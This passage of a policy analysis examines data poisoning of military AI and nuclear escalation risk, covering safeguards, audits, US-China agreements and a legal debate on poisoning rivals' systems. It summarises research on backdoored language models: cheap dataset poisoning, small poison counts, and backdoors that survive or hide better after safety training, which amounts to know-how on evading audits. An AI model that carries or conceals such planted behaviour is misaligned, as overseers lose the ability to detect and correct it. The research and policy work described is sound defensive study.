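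Korea and Taiwan depart from the theory in other ways, because Schelling's model has only two players. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and depends on an ally that does, so North Korea has to judge two governments, either of which could act on a false report. Taiwan could be harmed by a corrupted assessment made in Beijing or Washington without controlling either country's response. In NATO, one deceived government may be unable to start a war alone, but it can ask the 31 other members to help it respond to an attack that never happened.

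## Safeguards: what engineering, procedure and agreements have been shown to do

People have several chances to stop a false report before it misleads an ally or alarms a rival. Engineers can keep bad data out of the software, staff can check its output, and governments can ask each other what happened. There appear to be no published success rates for any of these safeguards in a working military headquarters, so the evidence comes mostly from laboratories and past accidents.

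### Keeping bad data out

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and when. For a drone's photograph of trucks, the record would name the drone and list every later edit. Engineers can protect the file with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. If an intruder changed the trucks' recorded position, the file would no longer match the hash.

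Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) why checks on training data matter. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, from which developers download the pictures later. If a website's domain registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and put up different pictures. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of a collection of 400 million images, or about 40,000 of them. Publishing a hash of each picture with its address would let developers detect the substitution, but they would also lose any picture that a website had merely resized.

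*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, recommends that agencies require such controls while people are building datasets and models, not only when a system enters service. But a good record does not make the data true, since a staged video of launchers could have an accurate record of who posted it and when. In the case of the school at Minab, a record would have helped only if it showed when someone had last checked the site and if commanders had acted on that information.

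Screening means searching training data for poisoned items and removing them. Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a screen removes 99 per cent of those along with 1 per cent of the sound documents. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, and about 100,000 sound ones would be lost. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so this screen would probably defeat the same attack. If the poisoned documents looked like ordinary text and the screen caught only half of them, 125 would remain, which might or might not be enough to plant the backdoor. An attacker who expected the screen could also add more poisoned documents.

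Filters have had mixed results against poisoned data. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, ordinary quality filters discarded most of the pages with planted comments, but rewriting the text with another model left most of the false claims intact. Hershkovitz finds that screening tools have difficulty detecting poisoned data designed to look valid.

Developers of a general language model can lose 1 per cent of their web pages without much harm. The loss could matter much more in intelligence, because many screening methods flag unusual items, and the first photograph of a new missile launcher is unusual. Someone would have to check the rejected reports, which would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

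### Auditing a finished model

An audit is a search for planted behaviour in a trained model. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

Auditors are more likely to find a model's hidden objective when they have access to its weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A defence ministry that rents a commercial model may have no more access than the fourth team. A dormant backdoor would also leave auditors with fewer clues than this secret aim, which influenced the model's everyday answers.

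Finding a backdoor does not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after standard safety training. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained the models against it, the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

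Hershkovitz says that audits are expensive and likely to miss small, well-placed distortions, and that methods for repairing a poisoned model are immature. Retraining can work against a deception that engineers already know about, as it did against the metal reflectors in RAND's radar simulation. Restoring an older model may be safer than repairing a poisoned one, provided the older model predates the poisoning and staff still have a copy.

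### When two sources are really one

Independent sensors help people notice faults that engineers missed. The sensors must be independent at every step from the original observation onward, and a commander looking at two different screens cannot easily tell whether they are.

Suppose two programs check whether covered trucks are launchers. Over 1,000 days, the trucks are launchers on 100 days and ordinary trucks on 900. Each program reports launchers on 90 per cent of the days when they are there and on 10 per cent of the days when they are not. If the programs use separate feeds and make their mistakes independently, both falsely report launchers on only 9 of the 900 days.

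Now suppose both programs use the same drone feed, and faults in that feed cause half of each program's false reports. Both programs then give false reports on the same 45 days because of the feed, and their other errors coincide by chance on about two more days.

| Programs that all report launchers | Days when the report is true | Days when it is false | Chance that the launchers are real |
|---|---|---|---|
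| One program | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, with separate feeds | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two, sharing a feed | 81 | 47 | 63% |
| Three, sharing a feed | 73 | 45 | 62% |
| Two sharing a feed, and one with its own | 73 | 5 | 94% |

A commander who assumed that the two programs were independent would be 90 per cent sure when the evidence justified only 63 per cent. Adding a third program on the same feed would not help, but adding an equally accurate one with its own feed would raise the justified confidence to 94 per cent. These figures apply to accidental faults. An intruder who controlled the shared feed could make every program using it report launchers whenever the intruder chose.

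Separate feeds cost money and slow down the work. They also conflict with the Pentagon's effort to replace older systems with Maven. A cheaper, partial measure would be to display the original observations each report is based on, so that an officer could see when two reports came from the same drone.

### Working without the software

A fallback lets people keep working, usually more slowly, after they switch off a system they no longer trust. Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for operating under uncertainty. A fallback can reduce a force's fear that waiting will leave it helpless, though it cannot prevent an intrusion.

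Some evidence comes from older systems. During the false alarm of 1979, NORAD's officers already had another way to communicate and knew how to use it, as did the Ukrainian army during the Viasat attack.

Replacing AI would be harder than replacing a satellite link. With Maven, an Army corps reportedly does the work of 2,000 people with about 20, and it could not quickly find enough extra staff if the system failed. A realistic fallback would therefore cover only a few questions, such as whether a site might hold nuclear weapons, and other targeting would have to wait. Staff would have to practise working without the software, because people who have only used it may not know how to compare the original images themselves.

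No public exercise seems to have measured how well a headquarters works after it loses Maven. Organisers could test this fairly simply by switching the system off without warning during an exercise and counting the decisions the staff delayed or got wrong.

### What human review requires

Human reviewers can catch a software error if they have something to check the output against. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship had the original intelligence to check against.

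A reviewer also needs enough time. If comparing one recommendation with its sources takes ten minutes, Maven's reported 1,000 recommendations an hour would keep 167 people busy around the clock. But US forces in Iran struck about 340 targets a day, and checking only those would take 57 hours of work a day, or about seven eight-hour shifts. It therefore seems feasible for a large armed force to review every strike thoroughly, but not every recommendation. Some targets would take far longer than ten minutes to check, and fleeting ones would allow much less time.

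Labels on AI-written text show readers which claims need closer attention. A label has to stay with the text when someone copies it into another report, and it should identify which passages the software wrote and which sources it used. If every document carries the same general notice that AI helped prepare it, readers will soon ignore the notice.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop an operation, and some assurance that a reasonable decision to stop will not end their careers. An officer who delays an attack on a real launcher may let it escape. But without the authority, a reviewer who finds an error can only warn someone who has less time to consider it.

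Critics object that human review, even when required, becomes a formality under pressure. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions people must make. The Patriot crews of 2003 and, reportedly, some staff at Central Command showed this automation bias.

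*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command, run for the Institute for Security and Technology. The players discounted advice from AI tools and had more confidence in human sources. The researchers suggest that this distrust may fade as people become familiar with the tools, and they leave the size of the gap in confidence for later study. Distrust is not a safeguard in itself, because a person who rejects all of a machine's advice will also reject correct warnings.

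Armed forces could plant errors to test whether their reviewers are checking. Airports already test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures and recording how many the screeners find. If targeting staff caught only four of 20 planted errors, their commander would know that the review was mostly a formality. The planted errors would have to stay out of live databases, unlike the exercise data that caused the false alarm of 1979.

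The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI for nuclear command with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and running simulated attacks that test the operators along with the software. These tests would produce better evidence than a demonstration under calm conditions, but the memo reports no results.

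It also identifies a gap in American law. A defence act for the 2025 financial year made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle concerns what happens after the president decides, so a president could follow it exactly while relying on a poisoned assessment in making that decision.

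### What governments have promised

Safeguards inside one country give its rival no way to know that a strange event was a mistake. Governments have therefore begun to make promises to each other about military AI. Most of these promises are short, and none includes an inspection system.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty. It did not define human control or provide for any checks, and it did not mention the warnings and assessments a leader would use to make the decision.

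The United Nations General Assembly has adopted a somewhat wider text, a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Its disarmament committee approved the resolution in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly passed it the following month by a similar margin. The text calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that contain AI, so it covers more than the moment of launch. But Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. The resolution also does not cover an ordinary targeting system whose errors end up in nuclear assessments.

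The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held their first AI dialogue, as Xi arrived in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. The two countries also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two arrangements a day later but wrote "AI" in both places. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version and reports that "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

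The difference in wording could matter if American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, because they might then not count an error by an older targeting program as an incident. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House presented the term as a new name for AI, so this narrower reading is possible but not the natural one.

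The larger problem is that the White House announced the US-China communication channel for AI incidents without saying when it would start, which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for such a channel each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting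 nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

Most of these examples involve software that does something visible outside its owner's networks. A corrupted military assessment is a harder case. If American officers discovered that an intruder had altered their assessment of Chinese missile forces, telling Beijing would reveal a weakness and perhaps how they had detected the intrusion. They might reasonably wait to call until the false assessment had led to a visible act, such as the movement of bombers. The channel would then work much like an existing military hotline, with the same risk that nobody answers or that nobody believes the explanation.

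By November the United States and China had made limited progress. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, summarised remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 November. He said that the dialogue had begun and that the governments "are establishing" the channel. He expected the talks to include methods of testing advanced models before release.

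Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That promise is broader than the one made in Lima because it covers conventional war. However, VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it contained no rule about military decisions.

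Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without describing them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that a three-way meeting with Putin on the same trip produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, as of 28 November, neither the United States nor China had yet explained how their understanding would work.

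Even a detailed promise of human involvement would leave decision-support systems largely uncovered. People approved the strike on the school at Minab and ordered the interception of the Chinese ship, so both operations would have satisfied a rule that a human must be involved. To cover such cases, governments would have to promise something about the quality of the information people act on, for example that an officer will examine the original evidence before any attack on a site that may hold nuclear weapons.

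### Why software is hard to verify

Other states would have trouble checking such a promise. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count bombers, but a decision-support system has no outward feature that shows whether people examine its output or merely approve it. The Federation of American Scientists' memo lists the inability to verify human control of nuclear weapons among the ways AI could destabilise rivals.

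If China allowed American inspectors to examine a targeting program and they found that it required human approval, they would still have to establish that the armed forces ran the same program. An engineer could also remove the approval requirement after they left. Inspectors with enough access to settle these questions would also learn how to fool the program. A country that fears an attack on its software therefore has a strong reason to refuse an inspection that might reassure its rival.

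Wehsener and colleagues see considerable obstacles to a full arms control treaty on AI. States do not yet know how much military benefit they would be giving up, and it is unclear whether an agreement should restrict the technology or particular uses of it. Researchers have proposed regulating computing power, data centres or data instead of regulating AI capability directly. This might limit who can train a large model, but it would not show whether a small one had influenced a nuclear warning.

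The researchers instead propose confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion without requiring a formal treaty. States could renounce AI in certain weapons, agree on standards for its responsible use, train policymakers, or improve their crisis communications. Better communications need the least verification, because each side can test a telephone line by using it.

RAND Europe's 2026 study for the British Foreign Office proposes measures that a government could mostly begin alone or with allies. RAND recommends that governments:

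- raise attacks on AI in wider international debates about AI governance
- share information with allies about threats, incidents and the difficulty of attribution
- review significant attacks afterwards to establish their causes and strategic effects
- build expertise across foreign policy, defence, security, cyber and AI assurance
- make military AI, nuclear command and critical infrastructure more resilient, with recovery plans and fallback options
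- set red lines and prepare responses and communication channels with rivals

Fallback options have the best support from past incidents. Reviews would help fill gaps in the public record only if governments share the findings. Red lines are the most doubtful safeguard, because a government that had publicly promised to retaliate for attacks on its AI might feel obliged to respond to a software fault. A red line based on visible damage would reduce that danger but would not deter covert tampering.

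### Should a state poison its rival's AI?

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published in Articles of War by the Lieber Institute at West Point, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military models so that they misjudge American equipment or battlefield conditions. He considers poisoning cheap to carry out and expensive to detect. Even the suspicion of poisoning might cause a rival to hesitate or return to slower human methods.

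Conti would treat poisoning as covert action, which under American law requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He would also apply the principles of the law of war before any war begins, so planners would target military systems, avoid civilian ones, and design the planted error to appear only in defined military situations.

International law may permit some data poisoning. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider operations against the data that China uses to develop AI. They think poisoning would rarely amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids. Depending on the intended result and the circumstances, it could still violate the rule against intervention if it coerced China in matters that a state may decide for itself. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful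 in itself, and stress that they are not advocating it.

Samuel White of the National University of Singapore is more worried about the period before a war. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he writes that the law of armed conflict can deal with poisoned data once fighting has begun. But states would usually poison the data in peacetime, when most of that law does not apply, and later harm does not make it apply to the earlier act.

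White also doubts that the damage would stay confined to the intended target. Civilian and military users share and reuse data, so false information meant for a targeting system could reach a hospital or an aid agency. Unlike sabotaged fuel, which ruins only the vehicles that burn it, poisoned data can pass from one model to another, and whoever planted it may be unable to remove it.

White looks for a basis for restraint in the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people protected by basic principles of humanity in cases treaties do not cover. Many lawyers think the clause applies only in armed conflict, and White accepts that extending it to peacetime would not produce precise rules. But doing so would at least oblige a government to ask whether it could foresee harm to civilians and whether it could undo that harm.

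Conti acknowledges that rivals may poison American data in return, and that the United States is particularly exposed because its armed forces use open, commercial and foreign data. He also acknowledges that a rival might keep using a damaged system and blame the United States for civilians the system kills. He believes careful planning and oversight can make these risks acceptable.

His argument is weakest for nuclear-armed rivals. He counts a greater risk of enemy miscalculation and misfires among the benefits. A missile that goes astray may save American lives in a conventional battle, but in a nuclear crisis the same confusion could make an opponent think an attack had begun. Planners can try to limit the poisoning to ordinary targeting software, but they may not know whether that software's output also reaches the officers who assess nuclear threats.

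Poisoning would also damage the incident channel that Washington and Beijing are trying to build. If Chinese officers noticed a strange assessment and called to ask whether the United States had tampered with their software, a truthful yes would end the operation and might worsen the crisis. If Washington lied and Beijing later discovered the poisoning, Chinese officials would have less reason to believe the next American explanation, even if it was true.
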